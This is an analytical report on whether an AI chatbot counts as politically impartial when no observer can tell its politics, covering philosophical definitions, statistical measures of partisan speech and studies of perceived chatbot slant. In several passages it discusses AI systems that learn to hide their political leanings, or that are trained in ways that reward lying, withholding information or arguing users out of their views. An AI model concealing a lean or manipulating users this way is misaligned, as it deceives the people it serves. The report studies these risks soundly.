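# Is an AI Impartial if No Observer Can Tell Its Politics?

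## The standard, where it came from and what it would take to be coherent

Political impartiality in artificial intelligence concerns how a chatbot should handle subjects on which its users disagree politically. Developers and researchers have proposed several standards for it. One, which this report calls the *undetectability standard*, is that an observer should not be able to tell from a chatbot's answers whether it is liberal or conservative in the American sense. The observer may be a reader, a panel of readers, a program trained to detect political leanings, or a hypothetical ideal judge.

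Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has stated the standard plainly. In November 2025 it published several character traits that it rewards in training, written in the first person from Claude's point of view. In one of them, quoted by The Verge, Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

*Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes how Anthropic trains such traits. Staff list the traits. Claude then writes messages a user might send that relate to one of them, writes several answers to each message with the traits in view, and ranks the answers by how well they fit. Anthropic trains a preference model, a second program that scores answers, on those rankings and uses it to shape Claude's behaviour. Human researchers check how each trait affects the model, but they do not rate the answers. If Anthropic trained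 the 2025 trait the same way, Claude itself was the first observer to judge whether an answer gave away a side. Anthropic also describes the traits as nudges and does not want Claude to treat them as rules without exceptions. Anthropic still uses this method, which it calls character training. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Claude's even-handedness to it, backed up by standing instructions that go into every conversation on Anthropic's consumer site.

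So the trait is one influence among several. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions to avoid the "woke AI" label* quotes another line on the list, about respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder takes the list as a sign that Anthropic was adapting Claude to the demands of the Trump administration, which had issued an executive order on AI neutrality that July. The dates only partly fit that reading. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) was corrected to say that Anthropic had begun training for even-handedness in early 2024, before the order. The correction doesn't say when the particular trait was added, so the motive remains open, though it matters less than it may seem because a company can adopt a good standard under pressure.

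### "Rightly seen as fair"

Two months later Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it intends Claude to have. It says that Claude should by default be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy" by people of every political persuasion. Most of that phrase, like the November trait, is about how people see Claude, but "rightly" requires that Claude be fair. A survey of impressions could establish whether people see Claude as fair but not whether they are right, because everybody might mistake a Claude that had learned to hide its leanings for a fair one.

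A few paragraphs earlier, Askell and colleagues apply the same thought to trust in general. They accept people depending on an AI as they would on a good encyclopedia, provided that their trust responds to whether the source deserves it.

The two texts also differ because "fair" and "on neither side" mean different things. A teacher whose students all know how she votes may still mark their essays fairly, and the students may know that too. She fits the constitution's wording but not the November trait's. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority over its other guidance and training, so on the company's own terms the trait is worth having only if it helps Claude to be fair and to be known as fair.

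Under the constitution, Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and it should always stay accurate on politically sensitive subjects. This divides political questions into kinds, which three examples will help distinguish.

- *Are humans the main cause of recent global warming?* They are, and the evidence is overwhelming. In the United States liberals accept this far more readily than conservatives do, so a plain yes gives an observer a clue.
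- *Does nuclear power kill more people than coal per unit of electricity?* It does not. Coal kills many times more, mostly through air pollution. The answer removes a common argument against nuclear power, which has had more support on the American right. It is also bad news for coal, whose political defenders are mostly on the right too, so an observer could take it as a clue in either direction.
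- *Should abortion be legal?* Facts bear on this question, for instance about foetal development or about what happens after a ban. But people who agree on all of them can still disagree about the answer.

An AI can decline to give a verdict on abortion without withholding anything it knows, but not on global warming or nuclear power.

### Impartiality concerns what influences an answer

Philosophers mean less by "impartial" than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes an impartial choice as one on which a certain sort of consideration has no influence. The philosopher Bernard Gert gives the standard definition of this kind in *Impartiality* (2005). On his definition, an agent is impartial toward a group in a given respect if and only if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain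 or lose from them.

The letters R and G are there because nobody is impartial without qualification. Gert's example is a teacher who grades her students impartially but calls on the boys more often in class. For an AI that answers political questions, the group is the supporters of the rival sides, and the respect is everything that goes into an answer: its claims, wording, omissions and order. The AI is impartial if its answers are not influenced by which side they help or harm. One also has to specify the sides. The November trait mentions liberals and conservatives, and an AI could be scrupulous between those two while giving socialists or libertarians little consideration.

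This definition does not mention an observer, and one of Gert's examples shows how much that matters. A baseball umpire resents that nobody appreciates umpires, so he changes his strike zone (the area through which a pitch must pass to count as a strike) every three innings, from wide to narrow and back. He stays within the accepted readings of the rule and gives no thought to which team gains. He is a bad umpire, and spectators will suspect him of favouring somebody, but by Gert's definition he is perfectly impartial between the teams. We can also imagine an umpire who wants the home team to win and shades four or five close pitches a season in its favour. He is partial, even though the pitches are too few for anyone to notice.

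Gert also denies that impartial people must agree. If they had to, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would mean that at least one justice was partial. An answer is therefore not partial just because it pleases one side. An AI that answers yes to the warming question helps one American party's case, but it is impartial as long as that effect did not influence its answer.

The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks that Gert's definition is too strict, because some rules, such as one that rewards workers by how much they contributed, require attention to who gains. His paper *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* proposes that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. In his example, Ivan must reward people in proportion to their contribution, and he ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people better. Ivan is partial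 even though he stays within the reasonable readings of "contribution".

Political answers leave plenty of such room. On the nuclear question, someone has to decide whether to count only deaths from accidents or also deaths from air pollution, and how to treat the disputed estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. An AI could choose among defensible tallies based on whom they help and still cite a respectable source for every figure. Hooker adds that people can apply a rule impartially after choosing it for partial reasons. A developer might choose a list of trusted sources for political reasons, and the AI might then apply that list impartially. Anyone judging whether an AI is impartial therefore has to examine its developer's choices too.

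Impartiality in this sense is also not enough to make an answer good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father flips a coin to decide which of his two sons receives an heirloom. The coin toss is impartial, but using it is wrong because he has already promised the heirloom to one of them. An AI that settled the warming question by coin toss would also be impartial, and over many questions no observer could tell its politics, but it would be wrong about half the time on yes-or-no questions.

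### Definition, evidence and target

People who appeal to undetectability can mean quite different things by it, and an objection that ruins one of them may leave another untouched.

Someone may define impartiality as being impossible to place politically. On this view, a perfectly hidden lean is no lean at all. Gert's umpire and his sly colleague count heavily against this definition, because in each case appearance and influence don't match. A defender would have to say that undetectable influence does not matter, which is hard to believe when it slightly shifts the beliefs of many people.

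A more modest use is as *evidence*. Here undetectability is like a negative result on a medical test, and its worth depends on two rates: how often observers fail to place an AI that is impartial, and how often they fail to place one that is partial. In symbols, where "unplaced" means that observers could not name a side,

odds of impartiality after the test = odds before × P(unplaced | impartial) / P(unplaced | partial).

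Suppose, with invented figures, that observers can't identify the politics of 90 percent of impartial AIs and 30 percent of partial ones. Observers are then three times as likely to fail with an impartial AI, so if they fail, even odds that the AI is impartial become three to one. If partial AIs become so good at hiding their politics that observers fail with 85 percent of them, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and the examiner learns almost nothing from a failure.

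Anthropic's trait is an example of a third use, as a *training target*. A developer rewards the AI for answers that do not reveal a side, hoping this will make its answers impartial. This use weakens the evidential one, because rewarding an AI for passing a test makes it more likely to pass whether or not it has the quality the test was meant to detect.

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, examines a related target in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Stray imagines a developer who trains an AI to have no effect on how its users intend to vote. The developer could measure any shift in their intentions and penalise it, and would probably succeed. But users sometimes have good reason to change their minds, and the AI would learn to stop them by arguing against them, hiding crucial information or lying.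 Whether a target of undetectability would also reward interference while looking neutral depends on what an AI has to do to meet it.

### What coherence would require

A standard can be incoherent in several ways, and to avoid one of them the undetectability standard would need a definite meaning. The phrase "Someone could neither identify me" leaves open who the someone is, how many answers they read, what they already know about the subject, and how far above chance their guesses must be to count as identification. Other standards of neutrality can have the same problem. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which reports a large survey of how people judge AI responses, starts from the observation that it is still unclear how to define political neutrality for AI models.

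The standard would also need to be *compatible with honesty and usefulness*. An AI must be able to tell the truth and answer the question while its politics remain hard to identify. The warming question makes this difficult, and so does a direct question about the AI's own views. In 2024 Anthropic considered training Claude to say that it had no political opinions. It decided against this, reasoning that models pick up leanings in training and that a denial would imply they are more objective than they are. It preferred a model that is honest about any leanings it has. But if an AI disclosed its leanings whenever a user asked, its politics would be easy to identify. This honesty can be reconciled with the standard if Claude keeps its leanings out of answers about the world and admits, when asked, that it may have some. A discreet professional behaves in roughly this way, but this is a narrower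 standard than the trait's wording suggests.

The last requirement is *sufficiency*, which means that meeting the standard should be enough to make an AI impartial. How strictly this requirement applies depends on how the standard is used. If undetectability is offered as a definition of impartiality, it must be fully sufficient, and a single partial AI with undetectable politics would refute it. If it is used as evidence, it only has to be more common among impartial AIs than among partial ones. As a training target, it could be insufficient and still be useful alongside other targets, but a conflict with honesty would rule it out because the training would then reward dishonesty.

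### The case for the standard

The main attraction of the undetectability standard is that people can check it from outputs alone. Gert's definition concerns the causes of an answer, which in a chatbot lie inside a network of billions of numbers and are hard to trace. Checking outputs can even be automated. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a prompt with which a language model grades a response from its text alone, without speculating about the question behind it. The grader predicts whether liberal or conservative Americans would view the response more favourably, chooses among "liberal", "conservative", "neither" and "unclear", and rates the strength of any lean from 0 to 3. Predicting which audience would prefer a response is not quite the same as guessing the AI's side, but the prompt shows how little work a test of this general kind can take.

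A check on outputs also means the public doesn't have to take the maker's word, which matters a good deal when trust is low. Roytburg reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A company in that position gains little by declaring that its intentions are good, but it can invite its accusers to read a thousand answers and say which party the author votes for. If hostile readers look for a lean and cannot find one, they have evidence that no statement of the company's values could give them.

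People do not generally expect one another to be impartial in private life, but they do expect it of people in certain roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists judges, umpires, journalists and representatives of public institutions. Many judges and civil servants keep their party politics private for legitimate reasons. A litigant should not have to wonder whether the outcome depended on how the judge votes, and an official may have to serve a government of either party. Askell and colleagues appeal to this custom when they write that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public do not. The comparison supports silence about opinions better than silence about findings, because a judge who keeps her politics private must still rule for one side.

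Scale strengthens all of this. Readers of a newspaper columnist with a lean can turn to another columnist, but a popular chatbot gives similar answers to a vast number of people. Askell and colleagues note that its errors can repeat across conversations in ways that are harder to correct than one person's. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of those in the United States on the company's consumer site touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01 percent contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If Claude has political influence, very little of it can come from endorsements, so it would have to come from ordinary answers about policies, candidates and the news, where a lean is hardest for a single reader to spot.

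Some evidence suggests that such influence is real. Stray recounts an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to hold a conversation and include their own thoughts, but didn't ask them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of every political orientation were more likely to say that they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, which is more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that November. Stray does not count the shift as proof of bias, because good arguments also change people's minds, and what matters is how the models did so. Still, a voter whose candidate lost support in such a shift could not easily tell whether good arguments or a hidden preference caused it. An AI whose side nobody could detect would at least give that voter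 less reason for suspicion.

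## How the test works: guessing a side from words

Testing an AI against the undetectability standard requires five choices: which labels the observer may choose from, which texts she reads, what she believes beforehand, how she turns her impression into a guess, and how often she may guess right before the AI fails. Any of these seemingly minor choices can determine whether the AI passes.

If the only labels are "liberal" and "conservative", the observer has to assign a side to every text, even a soup recipe. Additional labels need definitions. The grading prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* offers both "neither" and "unclear", which differ because a text may have no lean or may have one that the grader can't identify.

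The choice of texts matters just as much, because almost any chatbot would pass a test made up of questions about football. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, guess whether about 2,000 users of the forum site Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. They picked users whose comments consistently earned upvotes in one of two partisan forums, and checked the model's guesses against that forum's side. On political posts the model scored 0.829, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse on posts about sports, music and fashion.

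An observer's prior beliefs can outweigh the evidence in the text. She might start at nine-to-one odds that a chatbot is liberal, then read an answer that a conservative AI would be twice as likely to write as a liberal one. Her odds drop to 4.5 to one, or 82 percent, so she still guesses "liberal" even though the text is evidence that the chatbot is conservative. To test the text rather than her expectations, an examiner has to start her at even odds or measure how far her odds move.

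Suppose observers guess right 55 times out of 100. They would do at least that well by luck nearly one time in five, so 100 guesses are too few to show whether the words reveal a side slightly or not at all. The examiner has to set a pass mark, the highest accuracy she will tolerate, and then collect enough guesses to check it.

### Guessing a party from a phrase

Economists have already developed most of this method for human speakers. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) define the partisanship of speech as how easily an observer could infer a speaker's party from a single utterance. They applied the measure to speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. After dropping very common words and procedural language, they counted 508,352 different two-word phrases, which 7,732 speakers had used a total of 287 million times.

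Their observer is imaginary. She knows exactly how often each party uses each phrase, starts with even odds and hears one phrase. Write Rⱼ for the share of Republicans' phrases that are phrase *j*, and Dⱼ for the same share among Democrats. When she hears phrase *j*, the probability she gives to the speaker being a Republican is

ρⱼ = Rⱼ / (Rⱼ + Dⱼ).

Partisanship, π, is the probability that she assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

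π = ½ Σⱼ Rⱼ ρⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Dⱼ (1 − ρⱼ).

Half of the formula covers Republican speakers and the other half Democratic ones. π is 0.5 if the parties talk identically and 1 if they have no phrase in common.

Suppose a toy Congress uses only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax". Republicans choose "death tax" 80 percent of the time, and Democrats choose it 20 percent of the time. When the observer hears "death tax", she assigns a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 to the speaker being a Republican. When she hears "estate tax", she assigns 0.2. If the speaker is a Republican, the average probability she assigns to the correct party is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average is the same for a Democrat, so π = 0.68.

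An observer who always guesses "Republican" when she hears "death tax" and "Democrat" when she hears "estate tax" is right 80 percent of the time. The 68 percent figure is the success rate of an observer who guesses in proportion to her belief, so that she guesses "Republican" for "death tax" only four times out of five. Gentzkow and his colleagues describe their results as probabilities of guessing correctly, which is accurate for this second kind of observer. The best guesser would do at least as well.

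Gentzkow and colleagues put the probability of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 of the counted phrases, at 54 percent in 1873–75, 57 percent in 1989–90 and 73 percent in 2007–09. The rise began with the 1994 election, when Republicans used focus groups and polls to find wording that worked with voters, though the economists don't claim that this caused it. The level depends on the method. Stanford News' *American political speech is increasingly partisan, Stanford research shows* gives 83 percent for 2008, from an earlier version of the same research.

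Two parties can sound different because they discuss different topics or because they use different words for the same topic. To separate the two, the economists sorted phrases into 22 topics and calculated how much an observer would learn from the topic alone. She would learn much less than from the choice of phrase within a topic, and most of the rise since the 1990s also came from wording. Knowing that a speech is about taxes helps her less than knowing whether the speaker said "tax relief" or "tax breaks". With a chatbot, the user usually picks the subject, so an observer loses most of the information that topics provide, but she can still use the chatbot's wording, which is more informative.

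### Partisan words that appear by chance

Researchers have to estimate the true frequencies of half a million phrases from the speeches, and the obvious way of doing so gives badly wrong results because many phrases appear only a few times. If three members each use a phrase once, for reasons unrelated to party, there is still a one-in-four chance that all three belong to the same party (assuming parties of equal size). When they do, the obvious method treats the phrase as a perfect indicator of party.

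Gentzkow and colleagues showed how large this finite-sample bias is by assigning parties to speakers at random and repeating the calculation. With random parties the true value is 0.5 in every session, but the naive estimate was far higher. Relying on the naive method would have led them to conclude that speech was much more partisan in the past and that the recent rise was small. Dropping the rarest 99 percent of phrases did not remove the bias.

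They used two remedies. The first judges each speaker by phrase frequencies calculated from everyone else's speeches, so a member's own odd phrases can't count as evidence about that member. The second, which they prefer, pulls the estimated effect of party on each phrase towards zero unless the data strongly support it. With either remedy, the randomly assigned parties gave a result close to 0.5. They also confirmed that the corrected estimates held up on speakers whose speeches weren't used in the fitting.

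Anyone who searches a few hundred chatbot answers for telltale words will find some, for the same reason. The same precautions work: shuffling the labels to see what chance alone produces, and testing the words on new answers.

### An AI has no party

A member of Congress has a party on the public record, so anyone can check whether a guess is right. An AI doesn't vote or belong to a party, so "true party" in the definition of π doesn't refer to anything in its case.

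In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) raises a similar problem about programs meant to detect AI-written text. Before anyone can state such a program's accuracy, somebody has to decide whether "AI-written" means a text with any machine-produced words in it or one whose argument came from a machine. A program may reproduce the labels in its training data very accurately even when those labels have little to do with what its users want to know.

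An examiner could label an AI's politics by its self-description or by its score on a political questionnaire, but the two can disagree. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that they rated themselves as centrist, while their answers to the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, placed them on the libertarian left. Neither measure establishes the AI's side as party membership would for a person, so the examiner has no way to choose the true label.

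Another substitute is the side whose language the AI's text most resembles. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress and counted them in thousands of chatbot-written policy recommendations and comments on public figures. All the public chatbots he tested wrote more like Democrats. The method has some support, since its results on a million articles from 48 news outlets correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. But Rozado points out that typical Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance" and "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year" or "balanced budget". If so, a chatbot that writes ordinary English will sound somewhat Democratic whatever its politics.

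Data from Congress give another reason to distinguish sounding like one side from sharing its views. Gentzkow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between how Republican members sounded and how conservatively they voted, but it fell to 0.13 after controlling for party. A member's words are good evidence of party membership, which an AI doesn't have, but much weaker evidence of how conservative the member is within that party.

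A developer can also create labels by giving models further training on politically skewed material. Rozado's tests included two such experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. If an observer guesses which of the two wrote a text, her guess is either right or wrong. Her score measures how easy those two models are to tell apart, but not where an ordinary chatbot stands politically.

### What "cannot tell" can mean

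Anthropic's trait speaks of someone being unable to "identify" Claude as liberal or conservative. Read strictly, this is too easy to satisfy. One can only identify a thing as what it is, so if Claude has no side, nobody can ever identify it as a conservative, however conservative it sounds. The trait has to mean something like "take me for". Without a true label, that leaves at least three readings:

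- **Abstention:** observers say that they cannot tell.
- **Even split:** as many observers guess "liberal" as "conservative".
- **Resemblance:** the text is no closer to one side's typical writing than to the other's.

A single answer can pass on one reading and fail on the others, even though the readings sound similar. Suppose someone asks an AI whether nuclear power kills more people than coal, and it replies, "No. Per unit of electricity, coal kills far more people, mostly through air pollution from burning fossil fuels."

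Suppose a hundred people read an AI's answer that defends nuclear power and attacks coal. Forty-five take the AI for a conservative because of the nuclear power, forty-five take it for a liberal because of the coal, and ten say they cannot tell. The answer passes perfectly if the test requires guesses to split evenly, but it fails badly if the test requires readers to say they cannot tell, since ninety thought they could. Suppose a program then compares the answer with speeches by both parties, and the answer's phrases "air pollution" and "fossil fuels" are more common in Democratic speeches. The program puts the answer closer to the liberals, so it also fails a test based on resemblance. If the AI had written "smoke from power stations" instead, it might well have passed the program's test, though the hundred readers would probably have guessed much as before.

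Each reading also depends on something other than the AI. Cautious observers will abstain more than confident ones. Whether a panel splits evenly depends on who is on it, because readers often disagree about the same text. Resemblance depends on the texts used for comparison. For instance, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model to place each response on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text, where 3 is balanced between them. If the left-wing sample is mild and the right-wing one extreme, a response halfway between them is right of center.

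Abstention is the closest of the three to what the trait's wording suggests. If half of an AI's readers confidently take it for an opponent, it has not hidden its politics in any useful sense, even if their errors cancel out.

### The best possible observer

We can avoid depending on particular readers by considering the best possible observer. This observer has to tell apart two sources, a hypothetical liberal version of an AI and a hypothetical conservative version, which would produce the text *x* with probabilities L(x) and C(x). Schnell works through the same problem for human and machine writing.

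The observer knows both sets of probabilities and starts at even odds. Given a text, she names the version more likely to have written it. She is wrong when the less likely version wrote it after all, so each text adds ½ × min(L(x), C(x)) to her error rate. Adding this up over every possible text gives half the overlap between the two versions. Statisticians measure the opposite of overlap with the *total variation distance*,

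TV = ½ Σₓ |L(x) − C(x)|,

which is 0 when the versions write identically and 1 when no text could come from both. The best possible accuracy is then

½ + ½ TV.

In the toy Congress, TV = ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the best accuracy is 0.8, as before. Even a more careful reader can't do better, because the text doesn't contain the information they would need.

The formula makes undetectability a precise and very strict standard. An AI is undetectable to every possible observer only if its liberal and conservative versions would give the same answers with the same probabilities. This is close to a desirable standard, since a lean that never changes an answer does no harm. But the formula compares the two versions only with each other. If a developer trains both on the same slanted list of sources, both will have the slant, and the distance between them can still be zero.

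A chatbot also faces a harder test than a printed speech, because observers can ask it follow-up questions. Schnell extends the formula to an interrogator who chooses each question based on the previous answers. Each way of questioning produces its own pair of probabilities for the whole conversation, and the best interrogator uses the one that makes the two versions easiest to tell apart. Being able to adapt her questions can never make her guesses worse and may make them much better. An AI that reveals nothing about its side when answering a published list of questions could still reveal it on the third follow-up about school vouchers.

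### Observers with limited computing power

No real observer knows L(x) and C(x). Cryptographers deal with a similar gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. A computer with unlimited time could tell an encrypted message from random noise by trying every key, but no actual computer can, and that is enough for secrecy.

Goldreich and Sudan (1998) give the usual definition in *Computational Indistinguishability*. It considers a class of programs, such as all those that finish in a reasonable time, each of which receives a sample from one of two sources and outputs yes or no. The sources are *computationally indistinguishable* to that class if, for every program in it, the probability of a yes differs between the sources by only a negligible amount. Negligible means that as the length *n* of the samples grows, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³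 and so on for every higher power of *n*.

In *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024) use a version with explicit numbers, which suits politics better. Two sources are δ-indistinguishable for circuits of size *s* if no circuit of that size, roughly a computation with that many elementary steps, can tell them apart with an advantage greater than δ. For a guesser who starts at even odds, this caps accuracy at ½ + ½δ. A developer could then claim that no observer with specified resources guesses an AI's side correctly more than 55 percent of the time, which someone could refute, unlike the claim that "nobody can tell".

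The test must specify the observer's resources because programs are already good at inferring party from text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The classifier separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, which means that, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, it would score them in the right order about 94.5 percent of the time. This shows that an observer with modest resources can infer a lot from a few words. It doesn't show that a program could place a careful chatbot equally well, since members of Congress aren't trying to hide their party. And because programs improve, a chatbot that passes this year may fail next year without having changed.

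### Many answers together

An observer who has read many answers can guess the side more accurately than one who has read a single answer, by making a guess about each and going with the majority. Suppose each guess is right 55 percent of the time, which a developer might accept as close enough to chance, and the guesses are independent. The majority is then right about 63 percent of the time over 11 answers, 84 percent over 101, and more than 99.9 percent over 1,001.

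The same mathematics applies to juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* recounts that the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if jurors are competent and independent, a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. Here each answer serves as a juror. If each answer from an ordinary chatbot has a 55 percent chance of striking the observer as liberal, then after 1,001 independent answers she will almost certainly call the chatbot liberal, whether or not there is a true label.

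Making each answer reveal less only delays detection. Marcussen and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. The number of tosses needed to tell it from a fair coin is proportional to 1/ε². If a developer cuts what each answer reveals to a tenth, the observer must therefore read about a hundred times as many answers, which is little protection for a product that writes millions a day. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove that if human and machine writing differ at all, an observer with enough independent samples can tell them apart.

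Encryption avoids this problem because each sample leaks so little. If an observer's advantage on one sample is at most δ, her advantage on *k* samples is at most *k* times δ, and when δ is negligible, so is the product. But an accuracy of 55 percent corresponds to a δ of 0.1, so after ten answers the bound reaches 1, the largest advantage possible, and no longer rules anything out.

The weakest part of this arithmetic is its assumption that the guesses are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns against treating the words of one document as separate samples, and a chatbot's answers may also share quirks that mislead the observer in the same direction. If any two guesses are correlated at only 0.05, then 1,001 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the majority is right only about two times in three.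 An observer can reduce the correlation by asking about many unrelated subjects, but she can't count on removing it.

Pooling still works well on real text. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess from single texts on non-political subjects, it scored 0.606. The score rose to 0.799 when they combined its guesses about each Reddit user, counting only the texts on which the model was most confident. This also shows that an observer can do better than a plain majority vote, which gives unsure guesses the same weight as confident ones.

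Sometimes an observer can guess an AI's side only by comparing several of its answers. Goldreich and Sudan prove that there are sources which no efficient program can tell apart from *k* samples but which a program can easily tell apart from *k* + 1. In the simplest case, each sample is a point on a hidden straight line, and a program needs two points to work out where the line crosses the vertical axis, because one point gives no information about it. Similarly, an AI that demands two controlled trials before accepting a claim that helps conservatives may be strict with everybody, but it looks partisan if it also accepts a claim that helps liberals on the basis of one opinion poll.

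An AI can therefore pass the test on each answer and still fail when many answers are considered together. Most users will never read enough answers to notice, but a newspaper, a rival company or a government can collect thousands in an afternoon. A developer who wants the whole system to pass has to limit how accurately an observer can guess from a stated number of answers, which makes the limit for each answer much stricter. For example, suppose an observer guesses a side from each of 1,001 independent answers and goes with the majority. To keep the majority guess to 55 percent accuracy, the developer would have to keep each individual guess to about 50.2 percent.

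## Which observer, and what observers say of today's chatbots

Unlike the best possible observer in the last section, real readers have politics of their own, and two of them can read the same text and place its author on opposite sides.

Psychologists showed this with television news. In September 1982 Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, just after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city, and people argued bitterly over Israel's share of the blame. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network coverage of the massacre, 36 minutes in all. Beforehand, 68 had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. After watching, the students rated the treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased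 against it) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair and impartial.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

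Each camp thought the coverage favoured the other. The psychologists considered two explanations. Partisans might agree about what the programmes contained but disagree about what a fair programme would have contained, since an even split looks like a distortion to someone who thinks the evidence is almost all on one side. Or partisans might see different things in the same programmes. The students' answers support both explanations. The two camps reported very different shares of favourable and unfavourable references, and each expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. But a large gap in the ratings remained when Vallone and his colleagues controlled statistically for what the students thought they had seen.

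Neither the better-informed students nor the neutral ones settled which camp was right. Within each camp, the students who rated their own knowledge highest saw the most hostility to their side, but they were also the most emotionally involved, and the study couldn't fully separate the two. The neutral students' average rating was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warn against relying on their judgment, since Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel without realising it. The more knowledgeable neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps.

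The broadcast fails if observers must say that they cannot tell which side it is on. If their guesses only have to balance, the result depends on the mix of students who watched it. Weighting the two camps equally gives an average rating of 4.8, almost exactly "fair". Weighting each partisan student equally gives about 4.0, because pro-Israeli students outnumbered the other camp by more than two to one.

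The effect has limits. In a telephone survey just before the 1980 presidential election, 66 percent of 160 voters told the same researchers that the media had been fair, although 89 percent of those who saw favouritism thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, pilot studies using articles about Carter and Reagan found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants felt strongly about either man, and the election was over. A chatbot therefore has a reasonable chance of satisfying both sides on questions people feel fairly calm about, but even a perfectly balanced answer may seem hostile to both sides on the questions that make people angry, which are the ones developers worry about.

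### When the author is a machine

Readers also react to who they think wrote a text. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two experiments from the autumn of 2022 with a total of 1,197 Americans. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, with three arguments for it and three against, and only the byline varied. Readers who thought an AI had written the article rated its author as less biased than readers who thought a journalist had, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The label made no difference to people who already liked AI. The researchers suggest that sceptics rated the AI as less biased because they had expected something worse. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), which reports another experiment, also found that people thought AI journalists less biased, though they trusted human journalists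 more.

The first two experiments predate ChatGPT's public success, and AI has since gained a political reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, even when the researchers had told them nothing about bias. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. An examiner who wants observers to judge the text itself should therefore hide which chatbot wrote it, and preferably that a chatbot wrote it at all.

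Human readers also pay attention to different things from the phrase-counting programs of the last section. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, took opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster, and had an AI replace the emotive words with milder ones. This had no effect on how far conservatives trusted the headlines. When the AI reframed the issue itself, conservatives trusted them more, and liberals did not trust them less. A developer who replaces a few telltale phrases could satisfy a program without changing any human reader's mind. (AI models playing the part of conservative readers wrongly predicted that the milder words would work.)

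### What American readers see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how readers perceive chatbots' politics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans. The participants compared pairs of anonymised answers and made 180,126 evaluations in all, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

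On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies.

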